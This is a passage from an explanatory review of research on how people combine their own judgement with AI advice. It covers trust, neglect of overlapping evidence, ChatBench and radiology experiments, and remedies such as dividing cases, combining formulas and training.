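The best level of trust is 0.25 for the AI with 25 cues, 0.33 for the one with 50, and 1 for the one with 100. No level is high enough for the AI with 125 cues, because the worker should simply copy it. The best level therefore depends on how capable the AI is compared with the person and on how much their evidence overlaps.

Kong and colleagues prove that lowering trust below 1 can make a worker more accurate only if the AI is less capable than she is. Even then, lower trust only partly offsets correlation neglect if the starting odds are uneven. The right discount balances the AI's evidence against hers, but it leaves both too strong compared with the starting odds.

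A worker can also make the right decisions and still be too sure of them. Suppose her own evidence and that of the equally capable AI each support the same answer with a probability of 70%. With an overlap of 0.8, the correct combined probability is 72%. If she neglects the overlap, she arrives at 84% with full trust in the AI and 74% with trust of 0.25. Low trust reduces her accuracy with this AI by 0.4 points, but it brings her confidence much closer to the correct level. This may be worthwhile if someone else will act on the probability she reports.

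### Raising trust without explaining overlap

An organisation that sees its staff ignoring a good AI may try to persuade them to trust it more. This can raise or lower their accuracy, depending on the AI. Suppose the staff neglect overlap and a campaign raises their trust from 0.25 to 1. With an AI that has 25 cues, their accuracy falls from 76.2%, which is slightly better than they would achieve without any AI, to 75.4%, which is worse. With an AI that has 125 cues, it rises from 77.0% to 78.0%.

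In both cases the staff also become more confident than their evidence justifies, because the campaign did not teach them about overlap. Managers who judged the campaign by how often staff follow the AI, or by how confident staff feel, would consider it a success either way.

People may also come to trust the AI more when it is wrong. In 2024, the Radiological Society of North America reported on an experiment in which doctors received AI advice with either local explanations, which marked the relevant part of the X-ray, or global ones, which showed similar past cases. Doctors who saw local explanations tended to trust the AI more quickly, whether or not it was right. When the advice was correct, their accuracy was 92.8%, compared with 85.3% for those who saw global explanations. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 23.6%, compared with 26.1%. The experiment did not measure overlap, so these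 losses come from following bad advice and are not evidence of double counting.

### An estimate from two chatbots

Kong and colleagues applied their model to ChatBench, a public dataset from an online experiment with 643 people. Participants answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then after a conversation with an AI. They also stated their confidence in their first answer. The experimenters randomly assigned each person either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Kong and colleagues analysed 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people, all from conversations in which the AI recommended a definite answer.

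In principle, a researcher can separate a worker's awareness of overlap from her trust by having her use two AIs. Suppose both AIs are as capable as the worker, but one has an overlap of 0.2 with her and the other 0.6. If she allows for the overlap, she gives them weights of 0.83 and 0.63, a ratio of 1.33. Trust of 0.3 reduces the weights to 0.25 and 0.19 but leaves the ratio at 1.33. If she neglects the overlap, the ratio is 1 at any level of trust. The researcher can therefore infer her awareness from the ratio, and then her trust from the size of the weights. In ChatBench nobody used both AIs, so the comparison assumes that the two randomly formed groups reason alike on average.

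| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of people with the AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Overlap, inferred from how people used the AI | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Overlap, inferred from which questions people and the AI got right | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Change in accuracy from a simulated rule for when to follow the AI | +2.6 points | −1.4 points |

The AIs raised people's accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%, a gain of 21 points with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 24. GPT-4o alone would have done better than people with GPT-4o, while the difference between Llama alone and people with Llama could easily be due to chance.

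Estimated trust was 0.285 (confidence interval 0.25 to 0.32) with one method and 0.25 with a second. Estimated awareness was 0.32 with one of the methods and 1 with the other, and the two also gave different results for which AI overlaps more with people. The higher overlap estimates are impossible in the model because each AI would have to share more evidence with the worker than she has. Kong and colleagues prefer the lower ones, which they estimated more directly.

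They also conclude that people did not neglect overlap completely, because the model fits far worse with awareness set to zero. But this setting also forces the weight on a person's own evidence to be exactly 1 and the weights on the two AIs to be equal. Either restriction could cause the poor fit, especially since participants could choose only one of three levels of confidence, so the poor fit is weak evidence that anyone noticed the overlap.

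The estimate of trust may also be low because participants never saw the success rates used to calculate it. Kong and colleagues measured the AI's evidence on a question by its success rate over up to 50 attempts. In about 62% of the observations the AI was always right or always wrong, and the calculation treats these rates as 99.5% and 0.5%. A rate of 99.5% is log odds of 5.3, but someone who knew only that GPT-4o was right 88% of the time overall would have reason to use log odds of about 2.0. She would seem to distrust the AI even if she used everything she knew about it.

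### How much accuracy each error cost

In the model, the gap between a worker and a correct reasoner is the sum of the loss that neglect would cause at full trust and the further change caused by her actual level of trust. In the earlier example, a worker with trust of 0.25 who uses the AI with 125 cues loses 1.5 points, 0.5 from neglect and 1.0 from undertrust. With the AI that has 25 cues, the undertrust part is negative and cancels the neglect part, so the loss can't be meaningfully divided into a share for each error.

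For ChatBench, Kong and colleagues estimated only the accuracy lost to undertrust. They simulated a rule that picks between the person's first answer and the AI's when the two differ, using the person's confidence and the AI's success rate on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule picked the AI's answer in 92% of disagreements, while people did so in 70%, and it would have raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, it would have lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, probably because people had read the AI's reasoning, which the rule didn't use. The 2.6 points are therefore a rough estimate of the gain that better trust could bring, and the rule doesn't isolate any loss from undertrust with Llama.

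They give no figure for the damage from neglect, and their estimates of awareness are too uncertain to support one. The lower overlap figures suggest that the damage was small. With those figures, the model's formula implies that even complete neglect would lower a fully trusting worker's performance by less than half a point with either AI. ChatBench is therefore useful for studying undertrust, but the people and AIs in it shared too little evidence for it to reveal much about double counting.

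### People discount what others find

People may give AI advice little weight for reasons that have little to do with AI. In *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026), participants guessed how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red. They saw some random draws themselves and could learn about a partner's draws from the same urn. Each ball was put back after it was drawn, so the two sets of draws were conditionally independent and equally informative per ball. A correct reasoner would therefore give a partner's draw the same weight as their own.

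| How participants learned about the partner's draws | How much less they responded to them than to their own |
|---|---|
| Face-to-face discussion | 54% |
| The experimenter told them | 87% |
| The experimenter told them, then they discussed it | 46% |
| They sat beside the partner and watched | 41% |
| An online display | 17% |
| An online display, without having to click for their own draws | 4% (could be chance) |

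The face-to-face experiments took place in Chennai, India, with 500 people in one and 292 in another. The online experiment had 4,489 participants from Britain and the United States. Participants earned less because they discounted their partner's draws. With face-to-face discussion, an extra draw by the partner raised earnings 82% less than an extra draw of their own.

Distrust cannot be the whole explanation, since people discounted their partner's draws even when they had watched them. Most were also unaware of the discount. In the online experiment, 77% said they had treated both sets of draws the same, but these people still responded 15% less to their partner's. Doubling the stakes did not change the discount. It nearly disappeared when people did not have to click to produce their own draws, so part of it seems to come from having actively found the information. A doctor who studies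 an X-ray before reading an AI's output is in the position of the people who had to click, whose discount was larger, although no participant in these experiments received advice from an AI.

Earlier experiments had similar results. *Learning in the Household* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2021) found that husbands gave their wives' information less weight than their own, even when they knew exactly what that information was, and that both men and women discounted information from strangers. In *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence*, by Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues, people stated their beliefs in turn, after seeing the earlier statements. Those statements overlapped, so people could have counted the same information more than once, but the results fitted a model of overconfidence rather than one of redundancy neglect.

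### Is low weight a sensible correction?

Someone who suspects that an AI repeats what she knows, but can't tell how much, might reasonably discount everything it reports. This would work well with a weak AI whose knowledge overlaps heavily with hers. It would also limit her overconfidence with any AI and protect her from one whose probabilities are too extreme. The estimated weights for the radiologists and the ChatBench participants are both about a quarter, which matches the best level of trust for the AI with 25 cues.

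That match is probably a coincidence, because the AIs in both studies were strong. The radiology AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists by the study's main standard, and both AIs in ChatBench were much more accurate than the unaided participants. With the ChatBench figures, the formula for the best trust gives about 1.5 for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama, even for people who neglect overlap completely. These estimates are rough but well above 1, so discounting the AI's advice would have moved people's decisions in the wrong direction.

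A fixed discount also shrinks new evidence as much as repeated evidence, and it can't reverse an update in the wrong direction. In the earlier example, where the radiologist estimated 40% and the AI 30%, giving the AI less weight makes the mistaken rise smaller, but the estimate should fall if the evidence fully overlaps. The radiologists gave the AI little weight and still made such mistakes.

The discount also doesn't seem to be a response to overlap, since the participants who drew balls from urns discounted information that did not overlap with theirs at all. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes another experiment in which people underweighted AI advice, given as a qualitative recommendation instead of a probability. Its estimates suggest that people gave the AI more weight when they believed it was more accurate. Doing so is sensible, but an accurate AI may still repeat what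 they already know.

A more direct test would keep an AI's accuracy constant and vary how much its evidence overlaps with the person's. If people were correcting for the overlap, they would give the AI less weight as the overlap grew. Hossain and Okui ran a similar test with analysts' forecasts, and participants ignored most of the overlap.

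## What reduces the harm

A person can't double count evidence if she never combines her opinion with the AI's, so the most direct remedy is to keep the two apart. A hospital could also use a formula to combine them, tell its doctors more about the AI, change what the AI provides, or train the doctors. Researchers have tested only some of these remedies on people. For the others, they have only made calculations from existing data or proposals based on theory.

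### Dividing the cases

Agarwal and colleagues calculated which chest X-rays a hospital should leave to the AI, which to a radiologist working alone, and which to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. They used the reports from their experiment to estimate the cost of mistakes under each arrangement at every level of the AI's prediction. They then chose the arrangement with the lowest combined cost of mistakes and radiologists' time.

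The calculation assumes that a reading costs $10, about what Agarwal and colleagues paid per patient, whether or not the radiologist sees the AI's prediction, and that the AI costs nothing. It also assumes that a false positive is half as costly as a false negative, the median ratio implied by the radiologists' own recommendations. The dollar cost of a false negative is unknown, so the researchers repeated the calculation for a wide range of values.

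Suppose a missed case costs $1,000, a radiologist charges $10 per reading, and the AI's probabilities are accurate. If the AI gives a patient a 0.5% chance of disease, clearing him without a reading has an expected cost of $5, so even an infallible radiologist would cost more than she saved. If the AI gives him a 30% chance, clearing him has an expected cost of $300, and a radiologist who prevented a tenth of that loss would save three times her fee. She should see the AI's prediction only if it makes her more accurate, and in the experiment predictions between 20% and 60% made radiologists less accurate.

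For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if missing a case costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take on more cases, up to 51%, and read most of their share without seeing the AI's prediction. A radiologist who reads every case alone makes mistakes equivalent to about 12.4 missed cases per 100 patients. Dividing the cases to minimize costly mistakes lowers that number and also saves $4.90 per patient, because the AI handles almost half of the cases.

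If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own reading, far more cases would go to radiologists who could see the prediction. Even at a cost of $10,000 per missed case, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, but only because a radiologist who combined the two correctly would make the same decision. The other 79% would go to a radiologist with the prediction, since seeing it would not make such a radiologist's decisions worse. Dividing cases between radiologists and the AI therefore avoids the radiologists' errors without correcting them, and it gives up some of what the two could achieve together.

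The analysis covers one condition at a time, which makes the savings look larger than a hospital could expect. A radiologist has to open the image if even one condition needs her attention. If a hospital checks for five conditions, and each independently has a 51% chance of needing a radiologist, then 97% of patients would need one. Difficult conditions probably cluster in the same patients, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 51%.

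Radiologists might also behave differently once a hospital had divided the cases. A radiologist who received an X-ray without a prediction could infer that the AI was unsure about it. She might also pay more attention to the predictions she did see. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) reports a "scarcity effect", in which people tended to respond more to an algorithm's advice when they received it less often. The radiologists in the experiment saw the AI's predictions for half their readings, so their behaviour may not show how they would react to rarer advice.

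Regulation is another obstacle. Agarwal and colleagues note that the AI tools the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for clinical decisions typically support a doctor rather than act alone. If a hospital had to keep a radiologist on every case, it could still show her the AI's predictions below 20%, which helped in the experiment, and hide those between 20% and 60%, which did harm.

### Choosing what to disclose

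Agarwal and colleagues did not test their division on new radiologists. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports such a test, but with members of the public who checked facts online.

In the first stage, 1,501 participants each judged whether 30 statements were true. They could search the web, and they saw an estimate from GPT-4o, which had no internet access, of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true. When the AI gave 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, so they contributed something the AI lacked. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they would have done better by copying it.

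The researchers used these results to predict how accurate people would be under several arrangements, then tested those arrangements with about 2,000 new participants. For the arrangement in which people decide every case and see the AI's probability, the "predicted" figure is the accuracy in the first stage.

| Who decides | What the person sees from the AI | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy in the test |
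|---|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, person otherwise | Its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI when confident, person otherwise | Only the share of such statements that are true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Person | Its probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Person | One of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Person | Nothing about the particular statement | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time. Dividing the cases between people and the AI raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, and showing people the AI's probability for the cases they decided added almost nothing. This supports the conclusion from the study of radiologists that people and AI should mostly work apart. But the fact-checkers, unlike the radiologists, were clearly more accurate with the AI when they had to decide every case themselves.

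The predictions rest on Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's assumption that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability she sees. This assumption can fail when her information overlaps with the AI's. Suppose a display of "50%" sometimes means that the AI's own estimate is 50%, and sometimes that the designer has mixed statements the AI's information shows to be true with statements it shows to be false. The assumption implies that people are equally accurate in both cases. But a person with exactly the same information as the AI will be right half the time in the first case and every time in the second.

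With overlapping knowledge, people do better without the AI than the method predicts, because cases that are easy for the AI are often easy for them too. In the experiment, the researchers predicted that showing people the AI's probability would raise their accuracy by 6.2 points when they had to decide every case, but the actual gain was 3.5. Part of the shortfall arose because participants in the second stage were slightly less accurate with the AI than those in the first. The rest arose because participants without the AI did better than predicted, probably because of this kind of overlap.

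The correlation between the AI's assessments and people's unaided judgements was only 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones, so the assumption that the two are independent, given whether a statement is true, was nearly right. It is less likely to hold for radiologists, whose opinions were highly correlated with the AI's even among patients with the same diagnosis. Kong and colleagues also note that this approach leaves out conditionally dependent signals, which are the subject of their own model. The researchers reply that their best policy would remain the best under a weaker assumption, which allows accuracy to depend on everything the display implies about the AI's assessment. But the weaker assumption still requires full disclosure to help people more than vaguer disclosure, and the radiologists' results show that a precise prediction can do harm.

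When the AI already has all of the person's information, a simpler display may be better. According to Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) found that, in such a setting, people made better decisions when the AI simply recommended one answer than when it gave its exact probability. Leaving the decision to the AI would have been better still, since the people had no information to add.

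The benefit of dividing cases also shrinks as the AI improves. The August 2026 version of the fact-checking study replaces GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was right 86.4% of the time when it could search the web. The researchers estimate that people should still decide 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5%, but that this would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. If people saw Sol's probability and decided every statement themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These estimates assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024.

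### Combining the two judgements by formula

If a hospital divides cases between the AI and the radiologist, most X-rays get only one opinion. To use both, the hospital could ask the radiologist for her probability estimate before she sees the AI's, then combine the two with a formula.

The formula can allow for overlap even if nobody knows where the overlap comes from. Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients for whom the radiologist said about 40% and the AI about 30%. If 60 of them had the condition, the combined estimate for the next such patient is 30%, as in the earlier example when the AI's prediction already included all of the radiologist's evidence. If 144 had it, the estimate is 72%, as when the AI's prediction was independent of that evidence. Counting past cases lets the hospital find the combined estimate without the radiologist having to guess how much the evidence overlaps.

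In practice there are too many pairs of probabilities to count the cases for each one, so a statistical model estimates the missing values. In the radiologist study, such a model ranked patients better than the AI alone, but no radiologist worked under such a system.

The fact-checking study suggests that a formula may add little to a good division of cases. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky trained a statistical model to combine the AI's probability with participants' answers, and it was right 75.3% of the time. Dividing the cases gave 74.9% accuracy and didn't require people to state probabilities. People who saw the AI's probability for every statement were right 73.3% of the time across both stages, so the researchers attribute at least 7.7% of their mistakes to errors in combining the evidence. But these participants had seen the AI's probability before they answered. A formula that used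 their independent opinions might have done better, especially if seeing the AI's probability had made them search less carefully.

A formula also needs past diagnoses to learn from. If these are specialists' opinions, it will learn any mistakes the specialists share. It will become outdated if the AI changes or radiologists start to read X-rays differently.

When several advisers share evidence, a user can sometimes correct for this without data on past outcomes by asking each adviser for her own estimate and a prediction of the others' average estimate. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10. All the advisers have read a report that gives a value of 6, and each also has private evidence that is right on average. If they give the two equal weight, their estimates average 8. Each adviser knows that the others have read the report too, and her best guess about their private evidence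 is her own estimate. The predictions therefore average 7, halfway between 6 and 8. From the gap between 8 and 7, the user can work out how much the report has pulled the estimates down and calculate the correct answer as 3 × 8 − 2 × 7 = 10.

This method relies on people recognising the evidence they share. An adviser who neglects the overlap thinks the others have separate evidence, so she expects their average to match her own estimate. If all the advisers do this, their estimates and predictions both average 8, and the formula makes no correction. The method works best for people who understand the overlap but can't remove it on their own.

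Any formula that uses people's reports gives them a reason to misreport. Suppose a radiologist believes the probability of disease is 80% and knows that the formula gives her log odds half weight. She can cancel the discount by reporting 94%, which doubles her log odds. If many radiologists do this, the hospital's data will show that their reports are too extreme, and an updated formula will discount them further. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky left such systems out of their design partly because people might exaggerate, but did not test this. Paying radiologists for the accuracy of their own reports, as the chest X-ray experiment did, would give them a reason to be honest, but it might not be enough if they cared more about the patient's treatment than about the bonus.

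### Telling people what the AI used

If the doctor keeps the final decision, she may combine the evidence better when she knows what the AI has already taken into account. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, tested this on people who predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked.

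The researchers suspected that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights every time. Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 110 umbrellas based on past sales alone, while the algorithm, which analyses the same sales more accurately, predicts 100. Averaging the two gives 105, but the best prediction is 100, because the manager has no information beyond the sales data. The next week she reads a forecast of heavy rain, which should add 30 sales, so she predicts 140. The algorithm doesn't use the weather forecast and predicts 100 again. Averaging gives 120, but the best prediction is 130. She gives the algorithm too little weight in the first week and too much in the second.

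Participants did behave this way, and it increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which information the algorithm used, but not how it used it, reduced the error by 25%. In a third, the researchers encouraged people to depart from the algorithm's prediction only because of information they alone had, and the error fell by 34%. These results are among the most encouraging for any remedy, but they come from online participants predicting sales, and fixed averaging is not quite the same as treating two signals as independent.

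Both errors occur because people use the same rule regardless of how much information the other source already includes. A doctor could also follow the advice from the third experiment. Suppose the AI has analysed the X-ray and gives a probability of 30%, and the patient's history has a likelihood ratio of 2, given what the X-ray shows. She multiplies the AI's odds of 3:7 by 2 and gets 6:7, or 46%. The opacity counts only once, because she leaves her own reading of the X-ray out of the calculation.

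This advice can also exclude useful information. A radiologist may notice something in the image that the AI missed, perhaps because it received the X-ray at a lower resolution. If she uses only the patient's history to adjust the AI's prediction, she ignores that observation. The method therefore suits a manager whose extra information comes from a separate source better than a radiologist whose extra information comes partly from looking more carefully at the same X-ray.

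The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment knew that the AI had used only the X-ray, but they still treated its predictions as independent of their own opinions. This information was clearly not enough to prevent correlation neglect. It may have prevented some errors, but the experiment had no comparison group without the information to test this.

A radiologist can't learn from a list of inputs whether a prediction of 30% already reflects the faint opacity she has just noticed. Marking the relevant part of the X-ray might help, but in an earlier experiment, doctors who saw such marks tended to trust wrong advice more quickly.

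### Supplying what the person lacks

Developers could try to build an AI whose advice overlaps less with what people already know, instead of asking people to correct for the overlap. Kong and colleagues propose training AI to supply what the person lacks, and argue that this can make the person more accurate even if the AI itself does not improve.

Their model shows how large the effect could be for the worker in the earlier example, who has 100 cues, fully trusts the AI and neglects the overlap. An AI with 25 cues lowers her accuracy from 76.0% to 75.4% if she already has 20 of them, but raises it to 77.7% if she has only five. That is higher than the 77.2% she reaches with a much stronger AI that has 100 cues, 80 of which she already has. In the terms of Amin and colleagues, lower overlap both raises the value of what the AI adds and reduces the penalty for misusing it.

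A developer could build such an AI by training it on doctors' unaided reports together with the correct diagnoses, and rewarding it for improving on the reports. The AI would get a large reward for finding what doctors usually miss and none for repeating what they usually see. It might be inaccurate on its own, so a standard test would undervalue it. The developer would instead have to compare how well the diagnosis can be predicted from doctors' reports with and without the AI's output.

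Kong and colleagues have not trained an AI in this way. The closest supporting evidence is the earlier finding in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* that people improved more when an AI model had more information that they lacked.

A hospital could also change how it displays an existing AI's output. If it recorded the radiologist's opinion first, a program could show her what the AI's prediction adds to that opinion instead of the prediction itself. For the patient with estimates of 40% from her and 30% from the AI, where the AI has already used all of her evidence, the display would show a factor of 0.64 by which to multiply her odds. If she gave this factor its full weight, she would reach the correct 30%. If she gave it only a quarter of its proper weight, as the radiologists did with the AI's apparent evidence, she would reach 37%.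 That is too high but closer than her original 40%, whereas neglecting the overlap took her to 50%.

This display needs the same past data as a combining formula, and it works only if the radiologist's report captures what she knows. But she keeps the final decision, so she has less reason to exaggerate. She can also add something that occurs to her after her report.

Another approach is to point out facts and leave the conclusion to the person. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) analyses an algorithm that selects which features of a case to show someone who may also have private information. The paper proves that if users reason correctly about the algorithm's message, the designer does not need to know what each user already knows. The selection that is best for a user with no private information also gives the best guaranteed result across all the private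 information a user might have.

However, the proof does not hold for users who neglect the overlap between the AI's advice and what they already know. The designer can ignore users' existing knowledge only if they will allow for the overlap themselves. To protect doctors who do not, a hospital would have to find out what they tend to notice unaided. That differs between doctors, so an AI trained to help the average radiologist may repeat what one radiologist knows and leave out what another needs.

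### Training and feedback

Agarwal and colleagues leave it to future research whether training or experience could teach radiologists to use the AI better. The radiologists in their study first saw 50 example X-rays, which showed them how the AI behaves but not how its errors relate to their own.

After each statement, the fact-checkers saw the AI's probability, their own answer and the correct one. Despite this feedback, they gave the AI too little influence, and Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that learning had very little effect on accuracy. However, each participant judged only 30 or 40 statements, and overlap was small in this task, so there was little double counting for the feedback to correct.

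Ordinary feedback is also a poor way to detect overlap. A doctor who diagnoses an illness and later learns that the patient was healthy knows she was wrong, but not whether she misread the X-ray, trusted the AI too much or counted an opacity twice. She would learn more from a record of outcomes when she and the AI agreed. In the opening example, she expects 80% of patients with both an opacity and a flag to be ill, but only 40% are if the flag merely repeats the opacity. Among 20 such patients, she would expect 16 to be ill and find about eight.

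She would have to see about 130 patients to collect those 20, which is not many for a radiologist. But she would also need to know which patients were really ill. The number of combinations also grows quickly once she and the AI report probabilities instead of noting an opacity or raising a flag. A hospital could keep this record for her and show her how often patients were ill when she and the AI were both fairly sure. It could also show her cases in which both made the same mistake.

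Training could also teach people about overlapping information directly. When Enke and Zimmermann's participants worked with both independent and overlapping messages, most of the error disappeared. A course for radiologists could copy this by letting them practise with one AI that had information they lacked and another that repeated what they could see. It is unclear whether the lesson would carry over to real X-rays, where nobody can identify exactly what information the radiologist and the AI share.

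A course that taught radiologists only to rely more on AI would address their underuse of it, but could make their double counting worse. Training that works for one group may also fail with another. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that correcting fact-checkers' overconfidence in their own information would raise their accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their underuse of the AI's information would raise it by only 0.1. The radiologists, in contrast, gave their own opinions nearly the right weight and the AI's far too little. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice.

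Practice with an AI may even increase the overlap between a person's judgments and the AI's. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* describes a tension between imitating an algorithm and preserving what people do differently. Without advice, participants predicted a risk of zero in 10.5% of cases, which the algorithm never did. A radiologist who learns to read X-rays from an AI's predictions may become more accurate on her own, but she will also come to notice and miss the same things as the AI. Its agreement will then be weaker evidence that she is right than it was before her training.
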